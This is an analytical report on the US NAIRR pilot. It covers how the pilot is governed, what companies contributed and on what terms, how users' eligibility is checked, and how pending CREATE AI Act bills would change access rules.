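# Company contributions to the NAIRR pilot and the enforcement of its access conditions

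## What the NAIRR pilot is and who runs it

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is a US government programme that gives researchers and educators free access to computers, AI models, datasets and software. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, launched it in January 2024 and leads it with help from other agencies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (Bruch, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states.

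Some of the pilot's computing comes from systems that US agencies pay for. The rest comes from companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which continue to run the systems they contribute. Federal staff write the policy on who gets access and under what conditions, and grant-funded teams handle the applications.

This is a fairly ordinary way to divide the work of a research programme. It would matter more if governments agreed on a treaty limiting AI development, because each would want to know how much computing the others were using and for what. Could an arrangement like NAIRR's produce records that a foreign government would trust?

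### Computing terms

AI computing is used for training and inference. In training, a developer runs a model on a very large number of examples and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. In inference, someone enters a question or an image, and the finished model computes an answer. A large training run can occupy thousands of processors for months. A single answer usually takes seconds, but a popular service produces so many that inference also requires a lot of computing.

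Both run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Their use is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so eight GPUs running for a full day make 192 GPU-hours. The measure is rough, because a new chip can do several times as much arithmetic in an hour as one from a few years earlier, and the figure does not distinguish training from inference. For applicants who leave the choice of machine to the pilot's organisers, the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests giving both the GPU-hours they expect to need and the types of GPU on which their code has already run.

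Cloud companies rent out computing over the internet and often count it in money rather than computing time. A cloud credit is a prepaid balance, usually in dollars, that a user spends on a company's services at listed prices. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, $10,000 of credit buys 2,500 GPU-hours, but the user could also spend the credit on storage or on queries to a model that the company hosts. Converting dollars into computation therefore requires knowing what the user bought.

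An allocation is a time-limited right to use a stated amount of a resource. The pilot awards allocations to projects, with no payment in either direction. Anyone can access open datasets and open models through the pilot's web portal, according to NSF's brochure *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, but computing time and access to certain company-hosted models require an allocation, which projects must apply for. The pilot does not pay for the research, so applicants need separate funding for salaries and other costs.

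### From task force to pilot

NAIRR originated in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress directed NSF, in consultation with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to set up a task force to investigate whether a shared national resource for AI research was feasible and advisable. Its 12 members came in equal numbers from academia, government and private organisations. They started in June 2021 and published their plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. The plan's budget was $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for the computers, data and other resources that researchers would use.

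The pilot follows much of the task force's design. Under that design, NSF would house the programme, and a steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set its direction and select the resource providers. These would be universities, national laboratories and companies that run the systems and supply computing as a service. A programme office of eight to ten federal staff would oversee an "Operating Entity" outside government, which would manage daily operations, write the policies and set security standards for the resources. It would also set up ways to report, judge and remedy violations of ethics and scientific integrity rules.

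So from the start, those who wrote the rules were separate from those who ran the machines. The task force planned to bridge this gap by having agencies generally pay the providers under contracts built on a common set of terms. A government can write duties into a contract when it buys a service, but it has less leverage over a company that gives the service away.

President Biden took up the plan in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order gave NSF's director 90 days to launch a pilot in line with the task force's recommendations, and required the director to identify federal and private-sector resources suitable for it (Federal Register, 2023). Agencies chosen by the director had 45 days to report what they could offer, but the passage placed no such duty on companies.

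NSF met the deadline with 10 other agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and philanthropies, which it named in NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. They included chip makers (NVIDIA, AMD, Intel), cloud companies (AWS, Google, Microsoft) and model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta), alongside non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI. NSF divided the pilot into four areas:

- NAIRR Open, for open research on a range of resources, with coordinated allocations;
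- NAIRR Secure, for research that needs privacy and security protections, under the joint lead of the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy (DOE);
- NAIRR Software, for making software and platforms work together;
- NAIRR Classroom, for teaching and outreach.

Demand for the pilot's resources exceeded supply almost immediately. When NSF and DOE announced the first 35 projects in 2024, NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan said that 50 had received positive reviews and that resources were still short, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource pilot*.

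The pilot continued after President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had created it (AI Action Plan, July 2025, republished by the think tank CNAS, 2025). In a new order in January 2025, Trump had advisers identify actions taken under the old order that conflicted with the new policy, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind them (Federal Register, 2025). The administration later supported the pilot in its AI Action Plan, which recommended working with leading technology companies to widen researchers' access to private computing, models and data through the pilot (ETO AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan also called for a "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability".

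According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), NSF planned for the pilot to last two years, and after the Action Plan came out, NSF's acting director, Brian Stone, promised a "next phase." That phase is now under way, and Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* describes NAIRR as moving from a pilot that would have expired in January 2026 to a permanent part of NSF's work.

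"Permanent" may be a little strong, since NAIRR's legal basis has lagged behind. In mid-2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (2025) pointed out that Congress had neither fully authorised nor fully funded NAIRR. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to put NAIRR into statute, cleared the House Science Committee by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. Under the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), NSF's director would establish NAIRR on finding that the pilot had succeeded. The director could then fund an Operating Entity to develop NAIRR's policies and would oversee that entity's compliance with its contract. The amendment still defined the pilot by reference to Executive Order 14110, which had been rescinded more than a year earlier.

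### The governing bodies

The NAIRR Pilot's governance page cites the same order as the source of the programme office's responsibilities. The page also describes a short chain of bodies.

The steering committee heads the pilot. Every federal agency that contributes resources has a representative on it, but companies have none, however much they contribute. The committee appoints the members of the programme office, advises that office and reviews its activities. The task force had intended the committee to have more power, including the selection of resource providers.

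The programme office (the Pilot Program Management Office), one level down, holds most of the formal authority. Its members, who also come from federal agencies, identify and recruit partners, choose and fund the teams that do the daily work, and set the policies on partner participation, allocations and awards. The office has the stated power to write any new condition that NSF and the other agencies want to attach to the use of a NAIRR resource or to a company's membership of the programme.

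Three working groups carry out the policies, under teams that hold federal grants or cooperative agreements. The Allocations Working Group runs the application system and review procedures, manages users' allocations and coordinates reports on how much of each resource they use. The Portal Working Group runs the website. The User Experience Working Group helps new users get started and fills gaps in the support that providers offer.

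The resource providers operate the systems. The powers that the pilot lists for its committee, office and working groups do not include running a provider's machines. The organisers say in their FAQ that each resource has its own privacy and security features, which may differ between providers, and that some resources have their own eligibility rules. A project can therefore meet the pilot's general conditions and still not qualify for a particular machine.

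Company representatives take part in the matching committee, which assigns approved proposals to particular resources. Companies also organise a partner forum, attended by NSF, where they compare practices and give feedback on their resources and users. The forum has no stated power to make rules for NAIRR.

### The NAIRR Operations Center

In September 2025 NSF invited bids for a single organisation to coordinate this work, through solicitation NSF 25-546, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). By then the pilot had 14 partner agencies and 28 private-sector partners, and had served over 400 teams and educators in 48 states.

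A year later NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin, to run the new NAIRR Operations Center (NAIRR-OC). The award, announced on 1 September 2026, is a cooperative agreement worth $35 million over five years, a kind of grant under which the agency stays closely involved in the work. Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego centre, directs NAIRR-OC, which NSF calls the "operational backbone" of NAIRR. It will coordinate the providers, build and run a new national portal, support and train users, and take over "appropriate functions" from the pilot.

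The NAIRR-OC will have about $7 million a year, far less than the $55 million to $65 million a year the task force expected its Operating Entity to need. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the pilot's own teams still do part of the job on separate funding, but the gap suggests that the NAIRR-OC will have modest means.

NSF gives the center one task that bears on access conditions, "establishing appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources interacting with the NAIRR". "Partners" covers the companies, and "resources" covers their systems. NSF also required bidders to show experience in cybersecurity and research security, so that the center's leadership could set suitable requirements.

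Three limits come with the mandate. NSF will not fund the center to:

- carry out research projects of its own;
- buy or operate the hardware on which researchers run their projects, beyond supporting equipment;
- hold competitions to select and fund the resources that NAIRR offers.

The second and third limits matter most for enforcement. Under this award, the NAIRR-OC does not operate the computers, so it cannot build its security requirements into them. It also does not choose the providers, so it cannot turn away any that refuse those requirements. It has to work through the programme office, now the NAIRR Program Management Office, which oversees it on NSF's behalf, and rely on the providers' goodwill.

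The two host institutions run large research computers under other awards. The Texas centre, for example, leads NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility. Dan Stanzione, the centre's executive director, says in Bruch's article that the facility will provide computing and data infrastructure that NAIRR users will need. The people who write NAIRR's requirements may work in the same building as the people who run these machines, but there is no such overlap for a company's cloud.

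The new center is also taking over gradually. NSF's solicitation contains the following timetable, which the programme office may revise. The calendar dates count from the announcement of the award.

| Time after award | What is due |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months (about December 2026) | A Project Execution Plan covering all activities of the first 24 months |
| 6 months (about March 2027) | An updated plan for collecting operational metrics and outcomes |
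| 12 months (about September 2027) | The new portal in place of the pilot's website, and a plan for handling allocations and user support |
| 24 months (about September 2028) | Transfer of the pilot's operations completed, where applicable, and an NSF review of performance |

This list gives no separate date for the security requirements, but the execution plan would have to cover them if the center intends to start on them in its first two years.

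Until the handover, separately funded pilot teams continue to manage the review of requests and the award of allocations, maintain the request system and the database of allocated projects, bring new users on board and report operational metrics. The center's 12-month plan may propose replacing these teams, keeping them or a mix of both. Any transfer must take at least six months after the programme office approves it. On this timetable, someone who applies in early 2027 for time on a company's GPUs will still go through the pilot's allocation team.

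## What the companies contributed and on what footing

What an applicant can request depends on what the companies have contributed. NSF lists what each partner committed during the pilot phase, from GPU clusters to training workshops. Most commitments fall into four kinds: cloud credits, time on specific hardware, access to company-hosted models, and software or data. The table gives the largest and clearest ones.

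| Kind | Contributor | Commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud credits | Microsoft | $20 million on its Azure cloud |
| Cloud credits | AWS | Credits for at least 20 research projects |
| Hardware time | NVIDIA | $24 million of computing on DGX Cloud, part of a $30 million package |
| Hardware time | Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours, plus storage and staff time |
| Hardware time | Cerebras | Up to four exaFLOPs (four quintillion calculations a second) on its AI systems |
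| Hosted models | OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts; up to $250,000 in access for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Hosted models | Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers working on climate change |
| Hosted models | Groq | Access for up to 10 research teams |
| Software and data | Datavant | $2.6 million of tools and staff expertise for linking records while protecting privacy |
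| Software and data | Vocareum | $2.4 million of online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students |

The commitments with a dollar figure on NSF's list total about $57 million, including $50 million from Microsoft and NVIDIA. In mid-2025 UIDP, a group that connects universities with companies, put industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year, alongside $30 million that NSF had invested. For both industry figures to be right, the contributions that NSF lists without a dollar figure would have to be worth about $100 million over two years.

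The companies also set the dollar values of their own contributions. An NVIDIA spokesperson told FedTech (*When It Comes to Integrating AI Into Agencies’ Work*, 2024) that the company's $30 million consisted of 1,000 node-months of computing at $24 million, 1,000 software licences at $4.5 million, and training and events at $1.5 million. A node is one server, and a DGX server holds eight GPUs, so the computing comes to about 5.8 million GPU-hours at roughly $4 each. An extra software licence costs NVIDIA very little to issue, so the $4.5 million is closer to what a customer would have paid than to what NVIDIA gave up.

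The federally supported machines are large by comparison. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed five university systems with a total of 1,360 NVIDIA H100 or Grace Hopper processors. Running continuously, those processors would provide about 12 million GPU-hours a year, although NAIRR projects share at least some of the machines with other researchers. NVIDIA and Voltage Park together pledged just under 7 million GPU-hours for the whole pilot.

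### Who runs the machines

With cloud credits, the company owns or leases the hardware, sets the prices and manages the accounts, while the user decides what to run. The company can also favour some kinds of project. Microsoft's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025) promises preference on its larger GPU clusters to teams that can start immediately and keep the GPUs fully busy.

Hardware time can give a project more control, because one team may have a set of machines to itself for weeks or months. The company or its contractor still maintains the machines and can switch them off. According to NSF's announcement when Voltage Park joined, the cloud company offers time on H100s, and its staff work with the pilot's operations staff to match researchers with resources.

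Users of a hosted model don't get a machine of their own. The company runs the models and decides which to offer and which requests to refuse. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample request for applicants, for about $16,000 of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o over 12 months. OpenAI's $1 million contribution would cover about 60 projects of that size.

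Software and data vary more. Researchers can copy the Allen Institute for AI's Dolma, an open dataset for training language models, to any machine. Meta's Llama models come with a licence, but they too can run on a university's own computers. Other software, such as Databricks' data platform, is mainly an online service that the company runs.

The companies keep control of the systems researchers work on, except where researchers can download the software or data. Any account of how much computing NAIRR users consumed on those systems therefore has to originate with the companies.

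### NVIDIA DGX Cloud

Several organisations helped run DGX Cloud. NVIDIA introduced the service in 2023 to rent out clusters of its servers, but at first it ran on infrastructure from AWS, Google, Oracle and Microsoft, according to Tom's Hardware. A NAIRR project could therefore have used machines that NVIDIA managed in another company's data centre, though it is unclear whose data centre held the NAIRR clusters.

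NSF then paid the San Diego Supercomputer Center to support the users. The centre's staff were to help set up a dedicated system for each research group, monitor its performance and work out how best to run NAIRR projects on it (Bruch, 2024, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*). The money came from an NSF programme for early-stage, exploratory work.

NVIDIA gave the computing, and the government paid for some of the people who made it usable. NSF was better placed than it is with most private resources, because it could ask its own awardee, the San Diego centre, how the projects were going. But nothing in the published description gives NSF a right to NVIDIA's own logs.

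### What arrived

NSF's list records commitments, and the companies have used similarly cautious words. Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* described the $20 million as part of a "pledge" in January 2024, and two years later the company still said it had "offered" the credits. NSF lists GPU time and discounts from the hardware maker HPE only as a "proposed contribution". None of these pages says how much researchers have used.

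In mid-2026 NVIDIA published some evidence that it had delivered its contribution, reporting that NAIRR researchers got at least four DGX nodes to themselves for at least a month. A University of Michigan team, for example, developed AI models of molecules using a 40-GPU cluster and 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a supercomputer at DOE's Argonne National Laboratory.

However, NVIDIA gave no total. Bruch described projects that would use a 32-node cluster, which would take about 31 months to supply 1,000 node-months, but the pilot was meant to last 24 months. Either NVIDIA ran more than 32 nodes at once, or it spread the computing over a longer period, or it delivered less than it pledged.

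It is much easier to check what NSF got for its own money. In July 2024 the agency gave the San Diego centre $5.3 million for 34 new servers with four H100s each, and for two years of operation, according to Bruch's (2024) article on the centre's Expanse supercomputer. Those servers have 136 GPUs in total, the same number that Dahan and colleagues listed for Expanse in January 2026. The match shows that the machines exist and that researchers could apply to use them, but not how much NAIRR users ran on them.

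### The paused clouds

Three private clouds became unavailable partway through the pilot. A presentation by Michael and Middelkoop in September 2025 listed NVIDIA DGX Cloud, AWS and Google Cloud as "On Pause", and one by Dahan and colleagues still listed them that way in late January 2026. Azure, Voltage Park and a group led by IBM remained available. Dahan worked in the pilot's coordination office, and the person who supplied the September list worked on the pilot's allocations.

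Neither presentation gives a reason, and neither NSF nor the companies appear to have explained the pause publicly. Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA has since turned DGX Cloud into an internal platform for its engineers, but no public evidence links that decision to the pause. It is also unclear what Google stopped providing, because NSF's entry for the company lists its Colab notebooks, the Kaggle data-science site and a collection of public datasets, but not general cloud credits.

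AWS and Google Cloud are now open to NAIRR projects by another route. CloudBank, which the San Diego centre leads, has given researchers accounts on commercial clouds since 2020. A new version went into production in December 2025. In September 2026 ACCESS's *CiDeR Resource Detail* listed it as open to NAIRR applicants, who receive awards in dollars to spend on AWS, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud or Azure. (ACCESS is the NSF programme that allocates time on computers the agency funds.)

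NSF pays for CloudBank. An official quoted by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2025) said researchers would use it free of charge, as they do "any other NSF-funded computational resource". The award began at $20 million and has grown to about $37 million, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal spending. But when NSF announced the award, it also described CloudBank as an interface for companies' contributions to NAIRR. Some of the cloud credit may therefore be donated and some bought, and the public descriptions do not separate the two.

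Microsoft has moved in the same direction. By March 2026 it was telling researchers who wanted Azure through NAIRR to request a CloudBank award.

It is harder to establish whether new projects can get DGX Cloud. NSF named it among CloudBank's partners when announcing the award, but ACCESS does not include it among the clouds on offer. NVIDIA has since written about its NAIRR work in the past tense. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells grant-writing software, presented DGX Cloud nodes as available in September 2026. Its wording closely follows NVIDIA's, so I would not treat it as good evidence that new projects can get them.

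### Deep Partnerships

In 2025 the pilot added a track called Deep Partnerships, in which companies supply computing and also work with selected research teams. Topics, deadlines, project lengths and review schedules differ between partnerships, but the eligibility rules are close to the ordinary ones.

Microsoft offered to support up to three projects with as much as $3.5 million each in Azure credits, according to the University of Central Florida's announcement *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). The company was particularly interested in drug discovery, new materials and chip design. Teams would also get help from its experts and access to Microsoft Discovery, its platform of AI agents for research. In return, they had to be ready to publish their results, make their data and other products public as far as possible, and give Microsoft follow-up interviews.

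AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* gave a project period from 1 October 2025 to 15 June 2026, so a team awarded the full $3.5 million would have had to spend about $400,000 a month to use it all. Three such awards would have totalled $10.5 million. Microsoft does not say whether the credits came out of its original pledge, but if they did, three full awards would have taken more than half of it.

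Microsoft later named seven finalists, whose projects included work on Alzheimer's disease, carbon capture and stronger low-carbon cement. It did not say how many of them received credits or how much they received. It has since closed the call and told researchers to watch for further opportunities.

A second partnership divides the work differently among three members of the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. Mass Open Cloud runs the machines, Red Hat supplies the software that manages them, and IBM Research contributes open-source models and tools. Mass Open Cloud also stores telemetry (automatic readings from its systems), gives it to researchers, and will provide power consumption figures on request. This is more open than Microsoft's offer was about its machines, and it suggests that a provider can share operating data with outsiders if it wants to.

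The partnership gave Microsoft more say over the research than an ordinary donation of credits would have. Microsoft chose the topics that interested it most and gave the researchers its own new product to use. That may well be good for the projects, but it also makes the programme depend more on what a company wants from it.

### Donors and funded providers

The agreements behind the companies' contributions do not appear to be public. The best clue to their form is NSF's general process for organisations that want to support its programmes with money or in-kind resources, including cloud credits. The organisation and NSF first sign a memorandum of intent, which NSF describes as "a broad document signaling intent to collaborate and share resources". NSF has a template for the memorandum, and signing generally takes less than a month. They then write a partnership management plan covering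 each side's responsibilities, the resources they will share, the timetable and how closely the partner will be involved with proposals and funded teams.

NSF does not say that NAIRR's donors went through this process, and many of them joined before the pilot's launch in January 2024. Some may have sent a letter of commitment or made a formal gift. Credits that pass through CloudBank may be provided under an agreement with UC San Diego. There is no sign that any company transferred ownership of its computers to the government.

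University centres are bound by firmer terms. NSF funds the Operations Center and CloudBank through cooperative agreements, and the solicitation that sets the Operations Center's deliverables and deadlines is public. Federal grant rules entitle NSF to see an awardee's records relating to the award. If the awardee breaks the terms, NSF can withhold payments or end the funding.

DOE has similar authority over its laboratories. Contractors run nearly all of them under management and operating contracts, which allow the department to inspect the contractor's accounts and records. DOE has such a contract with the organisation that runs Argonne, which offers NAIRR users time on its AI systems.

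Without the text of a corporate donor's agreement, it is hard to say how much the donor may withdraw. The pause gives some indication, since three companies' clouds were unavailable for nearly four months or longer and there is no public sign that anyone paid a penalty. A memorandum of intent is usually weaker than a contract, although particular clauses can be binding. My guess is that a donor can stop taking new projects more or less at will. It is unknown whether the donor must let existing projects finish.

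NSF could ask for more in future. For example, the programme office could use its power over membership conditions to require monthly usage figures from every provider. But a company that objected could leave, and NSF would have no payment to withhold.

The companies have reasons to stay. NVIDIA's spokesperson told FedTech that the company expected to learn how its products performed in unfamiliar fields and to use that to improve them. Microsoft said it looked forward to sharing insights that could shape the full-scale NAIRR. Those benefits might persuade a company to accept routine reporting, but I doubt they would persuade it to open detailed logs to a foreign inspector.

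NSF has more leverage over cloud time that it buys through CloudBank, but its agreement is with UC San Diego, which deals with the cloud companies. The university would probably have to secure NSF's right to a cloud company's detailed records in its own terms with that company.

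## Who checks that users are eligible

Someone applying for a company's GPUs has to meet the same general rules as someone applying for a university supercomputer. The NAIRR Pilot's FAQ opens the programme to researchers and educators who are based in the US and belong to a US-based institution, such as:

- a university or other academic institution;
- a non-profit;
- a federal agency or federally funded research centre;
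- a state, local or tribal agency;
- a start-up or small business with a federal grant.

Microsoft repeats this list for its Azure credits and adds no conditions. Large companies are not on the list, but Michael and Middelkoop told applicants that other organisations, including commercial ones, may qualify. Applicants also need an institutional email address. The pilot does not consider requests from Gmail and other personal accounts, according to the call as published in *NAIRR Program* by Argonne's computing facility, the ALCF.

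Every user, not just the project's leader, must work through an eligible organisation physically in the US. According to Dahan and colleagues, users do not have to be US citizens, except on a few resources. For courses, teachers and students must also be physically based in the US themselves.

The eligibility of an institution, the identity of a person and the merit of a project are separate questions. A state university qualifies as an institution, but having one of its email addresses does not show that a person works there or that their project is a good use of GPUs. The pilot puts most of its effort into judging merit.

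### One proposal from submission to login

Suppose a professor at a US university wants 20,000 GPU-hours on Voltage Park's machines for a team that includes two doctoral students. The professor submits an online form, a CV and a description of up to three pages, which lists everyone on the team with their titles, affiliations and roles. For the first call, the NAIRR Pilot also asked for the citizenship of everyone who would need an account, because some resources are at federal facilities with restrictions. The professor must also declare any legal limits on the project, such as those on export-controlled code or patient records.

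Nearly all of this depends on the professor's word. The instructions do not require identity documents, employment letters or proof of a grant. An institutional email address is some evidence of affiliation, but universities also give addresses to visitors and former students. If the applicant were a start-up, someone could look up its federal grant, because the government publishes most of its awards. The instructions do not assign that check to anyone, but the pilot's allocation team would presumably do it.

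At least two peer reviewers then read the proposal, and more if the request is large or complex. They judge how well it fits the pilot's focus areas, whether the team is ready to start, whether the method is feasible, whether the project needs NAIRR's resources, how experienced the team is, and whether the resource estimate is justified. None of these criteria concerns who the team members are or who employs them.

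Reviewers do look closely at how much computing applicants request. Michael and Middelkoop's training slides include a weak request for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, which is 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants cited as precedents experiments that had each taken about 2,000 GPU-hours or less, and never showed how they got from that figure to 72,000. The slides compare the reviewer's job to grading a maths problem. The pilot therefore has a reviewed estimate of what each full-scale project should need, which would be useful to compare with what the project later used.

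If the reviewers approve the professor's proposal, it goes to the matching committee, which has a representative from every resource provider. The committee may give the team fewer hours or a different machine, depending on the reviewers' suggestions and what is available.

For each successful application, the pilot publishes the professor's name and affiliation, the project's title and abstract, and the resources awarded. Anyone can then check that the professor exists and works at the university. The pilot does not promise to publish the students' names, so an outsider could see which project received time on which machine but not who would use it.

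Onboarding, when the provider sets the team up on its system, takes another one to three weeks and is the best opportunity to check each person individually. How thoroughly people are checked depends on the provider. Chameleon, a federally supported cloud in the pilot, restricts who may lead a project because leaders carry "significant responsibility" for their users. Under its *PI eligibility* rules, graduate students usually have to ask a faculty adviser to lead. There is no public description of how Voltage Park would check the professor's two students.

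The process is lighter for a team that wants to try one resource for up to three months. The applicant fills in an online form, may add a one-page document, and gets a decision within two weeks. The amounts are capped, so a mistake would matter less.

### Can a company block a project?

Company representatives on the matching committee can normally see the proposals, which is why applicants who want only government-funded resources may ask the pilot to hide theirs from non-government partners. The representatives presumably also see at least part of the reviews, since the committee acts on the reviewers' suggestions. NSF's ACCESS programme explicitly lets its providers' representatives see requests and reviewers' comments, which it treats as confidential.

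The pilot's guidance to applicants does not cover what happens if a company objects to a proposal that the reviewers liked. ACCESS lets a provider decline a request, for example if the project does not meet the provider's own eligibility rules or the machine cannot run the planned software. NAIRR's corporate donors probably have at least as much freedom to decline, and the pilot has no obvious way to make a company accept a project it does not want.

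For ordinary computing, this only lets a company keep a project off its own machine. If Voltage Park turned the professor down, the committee could offer time on DeltaAI, a university system in Illinois with 456 comparable GPUs. The professor might wait longer or get fewer hours, but the research could go ahead.

Hosted models, by contrast, may have no substitute. A team that wants to find out how easily users can trick OpenAI's models into giving dangerous answers has to use OpenAI's models. The pilot was set up to support this sort of work, and its first call gave priority to testing AI systems and making them less vulnerable to attack. A company could decline a study that was likely to embarrass it and cite a lack of capacity. The team could not prevent this by hiding its proposal, because that option applies only to requests for government-funded resources. No such refusal has come to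 light, and a team with enough money could buy access as an ordinary customer.

There are good reasons to give companies a say. Their engineers know how many GPUs will be free next month, and whether software written for NVIDIA's chips will run on Cerebras's very different ones. A bad match could waste much of a project's time, and projects have to finish within 12 months. If a project involves export-controlled code or patient records, the company hosting it may also need particular safeguards and could break the law without them, so it would be unreasonable to make a company accept such a project without reviewing it first.

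Those reasons justify letting a company read a proposal and refuse it on technical or legal grounds, but not letting it refuse without explanation. Showing research plans to firms that may be working on the same problems is still awkward. The pilot warned its first applicants to leave out proprietary information because staff from several participating sites would read their requests.

ACCESS has more formal rules on conflicts of interest than the NAIRR pilot. Its reviewers may not judge requests from their own institution or from recent collaborators. Providers' representatives are generally exempt unless they are directly involved in a request, but they attend review meetings only as observers. NAIRR's guidance to applicants describes no conflict rule for the matching committee, where company representatives are full participants. Giving a written reason for every refusal would take little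 effort, and it would help the programme office see whether a request was refused because the cluster was full or because the topic was unwelcome.

### Hard cases

Suppose the professor's team wins its award and a third doctoral student joins four months later. The reviewers never saw this student's name. A team that wants more GPU-hours must go through a process similar to the original application, but the guidance sets out no such process for adding people. The student must still work through an eligible US organisation, but only the professor and Voltage Park are likely to check this.

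ACCESS has clearer rules for this case. The project leader may add users but must make sure each one is eligible. Every user's email address must match the institution they give, and one mismatch stops the whole project from making further requests. Users also must not have ties to anyone on any of several government lists, including those of state sponsors of terrorism and companies that the Defense Department has linked to China's military. ACCESS tightened these rules in response to a July 2025 NSF notice on research security. Dahan and colleagues' January 2026 summary of NAIRR's eligibility rules does not mention any of these lists.

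A student at a US university who goes home to India for the summer can apparently keep working on a NAIRR research project from there, unless the provider forbids it, because NAIRR's rule for these projects concerns the organisation's location. A co-author employed only by a university in Toronto would not qualify for an account, even if the two teams worked closely together. ACCESS, by contrast, accepts collaborators abroad if a US-based researcher leads the project and plays a substantial part in it. The leader may not act as a front for a foreign researcher.

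An email address does not help enforce any of these access conditions, because it does not show whether the user is in Ohio or Mumbai. Only the provider's login data would show that.

The last case is a start-up whose federal grant runs out halfway through its 12 months. The rule covers start-ups "with federal grants", but it is unclear whether a firm needs the grant only when it applies or for the whole project. The published process does not include another eligibility check after the award, and a request for more time would not necessarily prompt one. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which runs some of the pilot's machines, tells users in *Allocations* that an extension may depend on the project's scope and the resources available, but does not mention funding.

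Gaps between grants are likely to be common. NSF funds small firms in phases, and its *Basic Eligibility Requirements* allow a firm to apply for its second grant between six and 24 months after the first one started, so a healthy company could easily spend months between grants. ACCESS gives projects up to six months to finish after a grant ends, and NAIRR could sensibly do the same.

### The CREATE AI Act

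Congress is considering bills that would put eligibility rules into law. Senator Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, introduced S. 4441 on 29 April 2026 with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that Young presented it partly as a way to stay ahead of China. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. BillTrack50 lists no later action, though Chuck Schumer and Jon Husted have joined as sponsors.

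The House version, H.R. 2385, has advanced further. It has 35 sponsors, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, but LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) listed no action after that vote. The committee also approved an earlier CREATE AI Act in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but that bill never became law. Both current bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

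S. 4441, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), would bar anyone employed by the government of a listed country, or authorised to act on its behalf, from using NAIRR. The list comes from a defence procurement law and covers China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Under the bill, NSF's director "shall ensure" that users comply.

The ban does not depend on nationality. A Chinese citizen studying for a doctorate in a Michigan laboratory could use NAIRR, but an employee of China's science ministry seconded to the same laboratory could not. Many cases would be less clear. A visiting scholar on leave from a state-run Chinese university may or may not count as an employee of the country, and the doctoral student might hold a Chinese government scholarship that carries obligations to the state. The bill leaves NSF to decide these cases.

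The director's duty would still be a significant change, because a named federal official would have to answer for every user, including a student who joined after the award. The director would need to know who all the users were, but the companies set up many of the accounts. S. 4441 gives NSF no power to demand the companies' user lists, so the programme office would have to make sharing them a condition of membership and risk losing donors. The duty covers only the ban on foreign governments' employees and agents, so the director would not have to verify that users are based in the US or work where they claim to.

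The bill would settle some of the hard cases. Users would have to be based in the US themselves, which would exclude the co-author in Toronto but probably not the student who is away for a summer. A small firm would qualify if it "has received funding" from a federal agency, so a start-up would not lose its eligibility when its grant ended. But the bill's list omits state, local and tribal agencies, so their staff would be eligible only if the directors of NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved their agencies.

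The ban and the director's duty appeared in almost the same words in the *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, which lapsed. The older bill went much further on checking what users did.

| Subject | 2023 bill | S. 4441 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees and agents of listed governments | Excluded; NSF's director ensures compliance | The same |
| Other organisations that the two directors may approve | Categories of US-based organisation | Individual organisations, with no stated rule on location |
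| Audits | A process for auditing resources and research, including on safety and security | No provision |
| System security | Minimum requirements for everyone interacting with NAIRR, with optional stricter tiers | No provision |
| Reports of scientific integrity violations | Channels open to staff, users and the public, including anonymous ones | No provision |

S. 4441 would not stop NSF from requiring audits or the Operations Center from setting security requirements, but a future director could drop any measures the law did not require. The 2023 bill would have made someone responsible for ongoing audits of research on NAIRR's machines, which would have done more to reassure a suspicious foreign government than the eligibility rules would.

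### Research security and NSPM-33

Both bills also invoke National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021 to protect government-funded research from foreign interference without closing it to foreign scientists. Agencies that fund research must require applicants to disclose foreign jobs, foreign funding and any part in foreign governments' programmes for recruiting scientists, and can act against people who hide such ties. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run their own security programmes, including measures on cybersecurity and foreign travel.

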